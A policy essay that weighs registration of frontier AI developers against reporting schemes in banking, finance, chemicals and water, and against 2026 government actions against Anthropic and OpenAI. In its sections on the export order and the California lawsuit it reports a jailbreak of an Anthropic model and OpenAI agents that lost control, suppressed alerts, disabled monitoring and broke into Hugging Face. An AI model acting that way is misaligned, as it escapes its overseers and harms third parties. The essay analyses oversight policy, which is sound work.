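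Supporters have two good answers. First, the change would still require a new law. Opponents could fight that law on its merits, and the filings might help their case if they showed that most training runs were harmless. Second, the lack of a register hasn't protected companies from stronger controls. In 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and California's advisers proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown, though neither government had a register of frontier models. Officials who know little about a technology may be more inclined to seek drastic powers when something frightens them.

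The fear is therefore reasonable, but it is a weak reason to reject registration altogether. Legislators could require officials to accept every complete filing. They could also make the law expire after a few years, so that keeping or extending it would require another vote. But an expiry date carries its own risk, as the lapse of the chemical security programme showed.

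## What reporting without approval achieved in other industries

No government has run a register of frontier developers for long enough to show whether the filings are useful. But American regulators have spent decades collecting reports from other industries without gaining any power to approve what those industries do. Officials use some of these reports every day and have barely looked at others.

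### Nanomaterials: asking for volunteers

Engineered nanoscale materials have particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, far thinner than a human hair. At that size a familiar chemical can become stronger or more reactive, which makes it useful but possibly harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't know which of these materials companies were making or how safe they were, so in January 2008 it launched a voluntary programme to find out.

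EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes the program's two parts. In the first, companies had six months to send in what they already knew about their materials, including properties, uses and hazards. In the second, companies would sponsor new safety tests. To recruit companies, EPA approached more than 150 of them and 11 trade associations, and its staff gave talks at over 30 meetings.

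By the July deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had responded. By December, 29 had reported a total of 123 nanomaterials. EPA had no complete list to compare this with, so it used two outside databases, one of nanomaterials for sale and one of consumer products that seemed to contain them. It concluded that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials probably on the market. The figure is rough, because EPA had to guess which materials were in commercial production. When it counted each chemical once, however many forms it came in, nearly two-thirds were missing. Only four companies agreed to new tests.

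Most submissions described a material and its uses, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Companies also kept much of the information from the public, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* complained. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in a little over two years.

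EPA still called the programme a success so far. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials that an international working group had chosen for safety testing, and many of the unreported materials may therefore have been minor variants. The submissions also helped EPA find several companies that should have filed compulsory notices about their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes.

Those notices came under existing rules for chemicals new to the market. EPA had received more than 50 of them for nanomaterials since 2005, and it could respond by ordering tests or requiring a company to give its workers respirators. EPA was therefore getting safety tests on similar materials by ordering them, while its invitation had produced four offers.

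EPA eventually made reporting compulsory for existing chemicals too. EPA (2017) required companies to report each form of a nanomaterial once, including its production volume, likely exposure and any health information they had or could reasonably find. According to the law firm Wiley's *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule*, the first reports were due in August 2018, more than ten years after the voluntary programme began. Companies had to report new forms 135 days before making them.

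It's hard to tell how well the rule has worked. For the years after the first round, EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020) allowed for 285 responses a year. The agency received 27 in three years, according to EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection* (2024). Perhaps few companies developed new forms after 2018, or perhaps many ignored the rule or had never heard of it. EPA can't tell which from the number of reports, so it would again need an outside list to check against.

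A voluntary AI register would probably attract a larger share of the leading companies, because officials know who they are and five have already agreed to government testing. Those companies also run safety tests for their own reasons, while most nanomaterial makers seem to have had few results to send. Less prominent AI developers are more comparable to the nanomaterial makers. A small company training a model on biological data may be no more willing to volunteer than a small maker of carbon nanotubes was.

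### Bank reports: a duty that produces millions of filings

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is meant to help the government catch money launderers and other criminals. It requires banks, casinos and money-transfer companies to file a suspicious activity report on certain transactions that may involve a crime. The companies don't need permission to complete these transactions, and BuzzFeed News pointed out that a bank can flag a payment and still profit from it. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets police, prosecutors and regulators search them.

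FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports from all types of filer, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, including about 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. Spending ten minutes on each of FinCEN's 4.8 million reports would take officials 800,000 hours a year, or about 400 people working full-time.

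Investigators use the reports mainly as an archive and don't usually read them one after another. Somebody who already has a suspect can search the database for the name, and some federal agencies combine the reports with their own records to look for patterns. Agencies ran almost 64 million searches in fiscal 2025. A report that nobody opens this year may be useful in an investigation five years from now.

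Nobody knows what share of suspicious activity reports investigators use. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which kinds are worth filing.

The closest figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. The 19 members it surveyed filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank that kept track, investigators followed up with the bank on 4 per cent of its reports. This probably understates how many they used, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The institute also had a reason to publicise a low number, since its members wanted less paperwork.

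Auditors have better data on the simpler report that banks must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that in 2023 law enforcement agencies looked at less than 3 per cent of these reports filed over the previous ten years. Agencies probably look at a larger share of suspicious activity reports, since most large cash transactions are innocent.

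These reports seem much more useful when we look at how many investigations involve them. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing under the Act. Of those filings, 89.3 per cent were suspicious activity reports, so about one investigation in ten began with one. In 88.6 per cent of new investigations, someone had filed at least one report of some kind on the main suspect. The 88.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence of usefulness, because people who move a lot of money generate reports whether or not an investigator needs them.

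The low share of reports used would matter less if reports took little time to write. Banks surveyed by the same lobby said each suspicious activity report took an average of 21.41 hours, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Banks also have reason to file too many. A bank risks little by reporting something harmless but may face a large fine if it misses a crime. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties for breaches of the Act. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* warns that these defensive reports can delay investigators from reaching urgent evidence.

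Agreeing on which reports to drop has been hard. GAO calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent in 2018, but investigators objected. It was hard to tell what they would lose, because there were so few records of which reports had helped. FinCEN has since proposed a broader overhaul of the rules, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether it will make supervision smarter or weaker.

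An officer who needs a useful report may also lack direct access to it. More than 85 per cent of federal law enforcement agencies could search FinCEN's database directly, but only 54 per cent of state agencies and 1 per cent of local ones could, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Agencies without direct access have to ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search for them.

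Reporting by AI developers would differ from reporting by banks. A bank protects itself by reporting its customers, while an AI developer would be reporting its own models and might invite an investigation or a lawsuit. Officials should therefore worry more about AI companies reporting too little.

That could change if a law combined a vague definition of an incident with a very large fine, such as the $2 million a day in the AI Incident Reporting Act. A company afraid of missing a real incident might report every test transcript its software flagged. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far more than an office with ten staff could read.

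### Form PF: figures that officials can compare

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators knew little about private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. They relied partly on commercial databases, to which funds contributed voluntarily. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to collect better information to protect investors and help officials spot dangers to the financial system. Since 2012, firms that manage at least $150 million in private funds have had to report on them by filing Form PF.

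Form PF asks for each fund's size, borrowing, investment strategy, use of derivatives and types of investor. Most firms file once a year, and the largest do so more often and in more detail. The SEC gains no power to approve a fund's investments, and it keeps individual filings confidential. The first round covered 2,305 firms and 18,015 funds, according to WatersTechnology's *As SEC Grows Analytics, Form PF Data Quality Should Sharpen*. By early 2024 there were 3,923 firms and 50,368 funds, with about $15 trillion in net assets.

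The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2025) describes how officials use the filings. Software compares funds and picks out unusual ones, such as a fund whose reported returns don't fit its stated strategy. Some of these cases have led to examinations and enforcement investigations. Before examiners visit a firm, they get an automatic summary of its filings with suggested topics to ask about. Staff also use the data to check claims in the financial press and to estimate how a proposed rule would affect funds.

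The SEC shares the filings with the Federal Reserve, the regulator of derivatives markets, and the council of regulators that monitors the whole financial system. It also publishes more than 140 tables of combined figures every quarter, without identifying individual funds.

Officials use Form PF a lot, though it is confidential, but there is little evidence that it has improved anything. The main regular check is an annual staff report to Congress, in which the SEC describes its own work. The report doesn't include the number of examinations or investigations that began with Form PF, partly because such work is generally not public. It also doesn't include an estimate of the losses or frauds the SEC prevented. We can be fairly confident that officials read the filings and ask better questions as a result, but much less confident that investors or markets are safer.

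The data also took years to become reliable. When the SEC first reported on Form PF, it had only begun to check the quality of the filings, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Releases Annual Staff Report on Form PF Data Collection Uses*. In 2018 the SEC charged 13 firms that had repeatedly failed to file. Almost 12 years after the first filings, the SEC and CFTC were still rewriting the questions to get better answers, in *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2024). AI models may change several times in that period, so a register that took 12 years to produce good data would be of little use.

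Regular filings were also too slow in a crisis. If a large hedge fund lost a fifth of its value on January 5, its manager would have 60 days after the quarter ended on March 31 to file, so officials might not see the loss in a filing until May 30, 145 days later. In 2023 the SEC's *Form PF; Event Reporting for Large Hedge Fund Advisers* added a requirement that managers of large hedge funds report extraordinary losses, certain defaults and very large withdrawals within 72 hours.

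New York set the same deadline for reporting AI safety incidents as the SEC did for hedge fund losses, but the SEC's reportable events are easier to define. A hedge fund must report a loss of 20 per cent over ten business days, which an accountant can calculate. An AI company may have to decide whether a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Form PF is the most encouraging of these cases for supporters of registration, but AI differs from finance in other ways too. Funds all report in dollars, while two developers may use different tests to score hacking ability. The SEC can find outliers among thousands of funds, but an AI regulator might have five developers to compare. It would also struggle to publish anonymous averages, because each company could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about its rivals. The SEC's examiners could also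 follow up on a strange number, because they already had a legal right to inspect the firms.

### Water suppliers: reports that went to the public

The strongest measured effect comes from public reports. A 1996 federal law made American water suppliers send their customers a yearly report on the contaminants in their water and any breaches of federal standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to deliver it directly, usually by post. Smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a local newspaper.

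In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used data from 1990 to 2003 on 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts. They compared how violations changed at suppliers that had to mail water quality reports to customers and at those that didn't. They estimated that the requirement cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

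State officials already received suppliers' test results, so the new reports added little for them, but customers could now read about violations too. Households can rarely choose another water company, but they can complain to the manager or vote out the mayor, and a manager may fix a problem early to avoid embarrassment. The study measured violations, not what customers did, so it doesn't show which of these mattered most. Larger suppliers may also have improved for other reasons at the same time, although the comparison with smaller ones makes this less likely.

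The water may have improved less than the records did. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found in *Sampling Out* (2009) that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided violations by taking extra samples. Under the federal rule on bacteria, a large supplier broke the limit if more than 5 per cent of its monthly samples tested positive. A supplier with 3 positive samples out of 50, or 6 per cent, could take ten more. If those were clean, it had 3 out of 60, or exactly 5 per cent, and no violation to report. An AI developer could do the same by adding easy questions to a safety test until the failure rate looked acceptable. This is a good reason for a filing to include the number and type of tests as well as the result.

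A confidential register can't produce this kind of public pressure, because customers, journalists and investors never see the filings. The public transparency reports that California and New York require are more like the water reports. A government could also publish a few facts from a confidential register, such as which companies had filed late.

AI disclosures might have less effect than the water reports did. A water report compares contaminants with their legal limits, so a customer without training in chemistry can see when the supplier has exceeded one. No such limits exist for most dangerous abilities of AI models, and few customers could judge a long safety assessment. But a business that disliked what it read could switch AI companies much more easily than a household can change its water supply.

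### What the useful schemes had in common

These cases differ in too many ways to prove which features caused their results, and only the water study had a comparison group. The table lists the features that seem to matter most.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Number of filings | Easy to compare? | Who could act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's voluntary nanomaterials programme | No | 123 materials by December 2008 | No, companies chose what to include | EPA, using its other powers |
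| Suspicious activity reports | Yes | 4.8 million in fiscal 2025 | Partly, they combine a standard form with a written account | Investigators with access |
| Form PF | Yes | 3,923 firms in early 2024 | Yes, mostly figures | SEC examiners and lawyers |
| Water quality reports | Yes | One a year from each supplier | Yes, against legal limits | Customers and state officials |

Mandatory reporting seems necessary when a company has something to lose by answering. The SEC's data became more complete than the commercial databases because funds could no longer stay out of it. But the 27 reports under EPA's 2017 rule suggest that a mandate is not enough. The agency also needs a way to notice who hasn't filed. That would be fairly easy for the largest AI developers, whose data centres are visible in satellite images, and much harder for small ones.

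An AI register would almost certainly have few enough filings for staff to read them all. Comparing them would be harder if developers could describe their risks in their own words. The SEC gets comparable answers by asking every fund the same detailed questions. An AI regulator could start with the facts that are easiest to standardise, such as training compute and dates, and add a few tests that every developer must run the same way.

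Staff need training and good tools as well as time. FinCEN trained 15,300 people to use its database in fiscal 2025, and the SEC wrote software to prepare its examiners. An AI office with ten specialists would need less, but it would still need people who could recognise an odd test result.

Someone must also be able to act on what the staff find. SEC examiners can visit a fund, inspectors could visit chemical plants before that programme lapsed, and a prosecutor can take a launderer to court. EPA could require a company in its voluntary programme to test a material only by using a different law. Whoever acts must be able to see the filings, but doesn't have to work for the agency that collects them.

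The staff of an AI register could avoid one of FinCEN's problems with little effort by recording which filings led them to ask a question, order a test or warn somebody. After a few years they would know which parts of the form to keep and which to drop, and legislators would have better evidence than the SEC's description of its own work.

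## The objection that visibility without authority changes little

An SEC examiner who finds a strange number in a hedge fund's filing can visit the fund, but the officials who keep a register of frontier AI might have no comparable power. Suppose a company notifies them in March that it is training a model on a large amount of virology data, and the notice worries them. If they have no authority to forbid, delay or set conditions on training or release, the company can still release the model in July as planned. The public is no safer than if nobody had filed anything, and several of the government's few AI specialists have spent four months on paperwork. Politicians may also be slower to pass a stronger law, because they can point to the register as evidence that they are doing something about AI.

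The objection rests on the principle from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, that information has value only if it changes what somebody does. For example, a weather forecast is worth nothing to someone who will leave their umbrella at home whether or not it rains.

### Putting a number on knowledge

Decision theorists calculate the value of information as the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of choosing now:

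V = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

Here s is the truth about a model, a is an action open to officials, and U(a, s) is how well things turn out if they take action a when s is true. E is the average over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ means picking the best action available. In the first term, officials learn the truth and then choose. In the second, they choose without knowing it. If they would do the same thing whatever they learned, the two terms are equal and V is zero.

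Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause a loss of $200 billion. Officials can prepare defences at a cost of $15 billion, which would halve the loss. If they have the authority, they can instead block the model, which would prevent the loss entirely but cost $30 billion, mostly in lost benefits from the model.

Officials who know only this minimize their expected loss by doing nothing. That loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20, compared with 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 25 for preparing and 30 for blocking. If they can first learn whether the model is dangerous, they still do nothing about a safe one, but their loss from a dangerous one falls from 200 to 15 + 100 = 115 if they prepare, or to 30 if they block. Their expected loss therefore falls from 20 to 11.5 with preparation, or to 3 with blocking.

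| What officials can do | Average loss if they choose now | Average loss if they learn the truth first | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of a register that reveals 60% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare | 20 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Prepare or block | 20 | 3 | 17 | 10.2 |

The register in the last column misses 40 per cent of dangerous models but produces no false alarms. With it, officials who can only prepare would lose 0.06 × 115 + 0.04 × 200 = 14.9 on average, which is 5.1 less than they would lose without it.

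In this example, the objection is right about officials who can do nothing and half right about officials who can only prepare. But by the same calculation, the power to block models is worth nothing to a government that has no register and can't tell which models to block. Its officials should still do nothing, because blocking every model loses 30 and saves only 20.

### The assumptions that matter most

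All these numbers are illustrative, and changing them can make the objection much stronger or weaker. The most important is how much good it does to prepare. If defences cut the loss by only a tenth, perfect knowledge would be worth 0.5 to officials who can only prepare. If defences cut it by nine-tenths, knowledge would be worth 13.5 to them and 14 to officials who can also block, so the authority would add almost nothing. (The 14 is lower than the 17 in the table because such good defences would be worth preparing for every model, even without knowing which were dangerous.)

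Knowledge is also most valuable when officials don't know what to do. At a probability of 0.15, doing nothing, preparing and blocking would each lead to an average loss of 30, and perfect knowledge would reduce that loss by 25.5 for officials who can block. At a probability of 0.01, it would reduce their average loss by only 1.7, because doing nothing would nearly always be right.

False alarms reduce the value of a register whatever powers officials have. If it also flagged 10 per cent of the safe models, it would be worth 3.75 instead of 5.1 to officials who can only prepare, and 7.5 instead of 10.2 to those who can block. If it flagged 40 per cent of them, only one in seven flagged models would be dangerous, and the register would be worth nothing because officials would do best to ignore it.

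The formula also assumes that officials choose well. Under that assumption, information can never do harm, because officials can always ignore it, but a real government may respond foolishly to an alarming report.

### Warning the people who can defend themselves

Supporters of registration can reply first that officials can warn other people without having authority over developers. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, cites a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies give CAISI, the American testing centre, access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The government could then look for threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, without a new law.

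This reply is strongest for cyberattacks. A bank that learns in March that a model due out in July will be good at finding flaws in its software has four months to find and fix them. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, since four months is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine. It is weakest for a model that escapes its developer's control, because outsiders can't easily prepare for an attack when they don't know the target.

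Confidentiality is another difficulty. Officials can't tell ten thousand hospitals what is in a secret filing, so they would have to send a vague warning, and a hospital with a long list of overdue repairs may not act on it. Officials also don't always act on the warnings they get themselves. According to the Institute for Progress, the US government had more than a year's notice of the hacking abilities that alarmed it in the spring of 2026.

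Blocking a model can also make it harder to prepare. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, cyber defenders in allied countries lost access too, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The worked example treats blocking as a fixed loss of 30, but the real loss is higher if the model is one of the best tools for defending against other models.

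### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A second reply is that governments already have general powers they can use once they know about a danger. The same order is the best test of this reply. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody within hours.

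The department used export law, which lets it require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. With an "is informed" letter, it can impose that requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on anything like this scale.

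The knowledge behind the order did not come from a register. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

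The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said it could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It added that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

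Officials knew Fable 5 existed without a register, because Anthropic was already selling it, but they needed a way to check whether its safeguards were worse than its rivals'. If every developer had filed the results of the same jailbreak tests, officials could have compared them in an afternoon. It's less certain that they would have, because CAISI had tested one of the two models only days earlier and its findings reportedly had little influence on the decision. Filing the results would have helped no more if officials ignored them than if they lacked the power to act on them.

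### Was the order lawful?

Export law covers the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Anthropic would clearly release technology by giving a foreign employee a copy of a model's weights. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. Under the department's 2016 rule, potential access to technology isn't enough to count as a release, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export law.

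The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But export rules let companies share a program's machine-readable form with foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it. If sharing a program isn't a release despite that possibility, it's hard to see why a similar possibility should make answering questions one.

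The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners and didn't explain what military use the department feared. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order's legal basis is at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. The Harvard essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain, and its argument about ordinary customers seems stronger. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department lifted the restrictions a week later, before the court had much chance to decide.

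### Was it well aimed?

The order was very effective at stopping people from using the models, since both were gone within hours, but it was poorly aimed in most other respects. Its terms shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, which made it harder to believe that safety was the only motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government applied it after release and without any formal test or agreed threshold.

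The department relaxed the order on June 26. Tech Policy Press quotes its letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Four days later, the department lifted the remaining restrictions. It did not publish an explanation of what had changed in eighteen days, so other companies couldn't learn from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

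After the order against Anthropic, other developers learned to be careful. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank often criticizes the president, but its reading of the timing is reasonable, because he had signed the executive order disclaiming mandatory licensing only ten days before the order against Anthropic.

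So a government without a licensing law may still be able to stop a model, at least for a while. That weakens the objection, but export law is a poor substitute for authority that Congress has granted. It worked here only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign customers from its American ones. A company that checked nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Export law is weaker still against models a company keeps for itself, since American staff could keep using them whatever the department ordered. Outsiders know least about these models, so officials would learn the most about them from a good register, but would also have the least power over them.

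### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. He sued under two general laws rather than the state's AI safety law, SB 53. One forbids unfair and unlawful business practices, and the other deals with public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the public.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, while assuring the public that its tests were secure. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI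 laboratory has found. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

California also had no register to draw on. It had OpenAI's public statements and the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

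A wider reporting duty would have helped a good deal. The state learned of the 80 incidents only because it was already investigating a famous one. If OpenAI had had to report each loss of control as it happened, officials might have noticed the pattern before the agents reached Hugging Face. Lawyers can argue for months about the scope of a subpoena, but a standard form that every developer must fill in leaves them less to dispute. A list of companies and models would not have been enough, because the state needed to know what had gone wrong.

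The lawsuit has a firmer legal footing than the export order, since Bonta must prove the case in open court and OpenAI can answer it. But it's much slower. Bonta filed it four months after the break-in, and a judge could take years to decide it. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky ones, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant it finds responsible. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer instead could make it much larger. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fine.

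Unlike export controls, a lawsuit can deal with a model the company never meant to release. But lawsuits usually come after harm has occurred, and they may make companies less open. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude it's safer not to disclose such incidents. A legal duty to report would reduce that risk, because silence would carry a penalty too.

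### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had something close to the authority that the objection calls for. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict the model's sale in Europe, or to withdraw or recall the model.

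A provider that refuses risks the Act's maximum fine, which is €1.5 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. New York's fine of $1,000 a day would take more than 4,000 years to reach that amount.

These powers have a much better legal basis than the American order. The Act sets out who can use them, for what reasons and in what sequence, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission also has information to act on, because Article 52 makes providers notify it of their largest models. In the worked example's table, the Commission would belong in the bottom row, with officials who can both prepare and block.

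But that applies only to models for sale in Europe. A recall would not affect a model that an American company uses only internally, and the Act's exemption for research and testing may put such a model outside the Commission's authority altogether. The Commission also started cautiously, by sending providers written questions in late August. Even a government with ample authority has to learn what is happening before it can use that authority sensibly.

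### New laws and watched companies

Another reply is that information can lead to authority. Hadfield expects the register's experts to recognise risks that then prompt other parts of government to make laws. The June executive order could help in the same way, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The order disclaims licensing, but it calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, and any later licensing law would need such a benchmark.

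But legislation is too slow to deal with the model that prompted it. California's government took four months after the break-in at Hugging Face to produce a list of recommendations, and its legislature has not yet acted on them. In the earlier example of a training run on 100,000 chips, officials would have 102 days between the filing deadline and the end of training. A filing might therefore lead to a good law about the model's successors, but officials would have to deal with the model itself using the powers they already had.

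Registration could also make developers more careful, even if officials do nothing. The formula leaves this out because it treats the chance of danger as fixed. Suppose filling in the forms leads companies to catch enough mistakes to reduce that chance from 0.1 to 0.09. The average loss would fall from 20 to 18. Registration would then be worth 2 to a government with no powers, although the value of knowledge in the table is zero.

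In Hadfield's modest version of this argument, a company that must describe its models has to keep good internal records of them. That seems right, given that OpenAI lost track of one version of the model that attacked Hugging Face. It's less clear that companies behave better because officials are reading about them. Massachusetts water suppliers cut their violations when they had to write to their customers, who could complain, but a company would have little to fear from officials who could read a confidential register and had no powers to act on it. OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market, so fear of government action is a more likely cause than fear of what officials might learn.

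### The off-switch in Hadfield's proposal

The objection doesn't fully apply to Hadfield's proposal, which gives officials more authority than the word "registration" suggests. Buyers would have to check a model's registration, much as employers must check that a new employee has the right to work. Suspending a registration would therefore be what Hadfield calls an "off-switch", because every law-abiding customer would have to stop using the model.

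Suppose one developer files test results showing that its new model has a dangerous ability, and officials see that a second developer, with a similar model already on sale, has never tested for that ability. Officials could suspend the second model's registration until the company had run the test. Customers' software would check the register, perhaps every time it sent the model a request, and stop sending requests if the registration was suspended. Officials wouldn't have to find each customer, and the method would work equally well on a foreign developer with no office in the country.

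Registration that officials can suspend still differs from a licence, because a developer can start selling as soon as it has filed, and officials must act to stop it. But the power to suspend a registration is a power to forbid sales, whatever the government calls it. Supporters can't cite that power to answer this objection while also promising that registration involves no authority.

Hadfield would have officials use the switch when they detect "significant enough risks", but does not specify how large the risk must be, who decides, how long a suspension can last or how a company could appeal. Without those rules, an official could use the switch much as the Commerce Department used export law in June. Suspending a model would also cut off all its users at once, including any hospital that relied on it, so officials might hesitate to use the switch even when they should.

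The off-switch, like export controls, restricts sales. It wouldn't stop a developer from using its own unreleased model, because there would be no buyer to check the register. Neither New York's register nor the FRONTIER Act's has such a switch, although the Act would separately let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models. The objection therefore weakens the case for the registers lawmakers have written more than the case for the one Hadfield designed.

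### Who should be able to stop a model

Those who want visibility first worry about how politicians would use the power to block. The James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power", however good its designers' intentions. Events in June gave that prediction some support, but they also showed that the government could find a choke point without Congress creating one. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the order against Anthropic amounted to the mandatory approval that the president had just disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary scheme. If that's right, refusing to pass a law left officials to exercise political control of AI with no published standards.

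David Sacks rejects an approval regime for a different reason. In September, he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, and told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He has since called Anthropic's plan for regulation "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. This is a real danger, because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. But Sacks also defended the export order, which gave officials more discretion over a model than most licensing proposals would.

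Liability doesn't require anyone in government to predict which models are dangerous. Europe is about to rely on it more, as strict product liability rules take effect there on December 9. But a company can pay for harm only up to what it owns, and a bad enough catastrophe would cost more. Courts would also need to know what a developer knew and when. A dated filing with test results would be excellent evidence of that, so a register could be useful even to a government that never wanted to approve anything.

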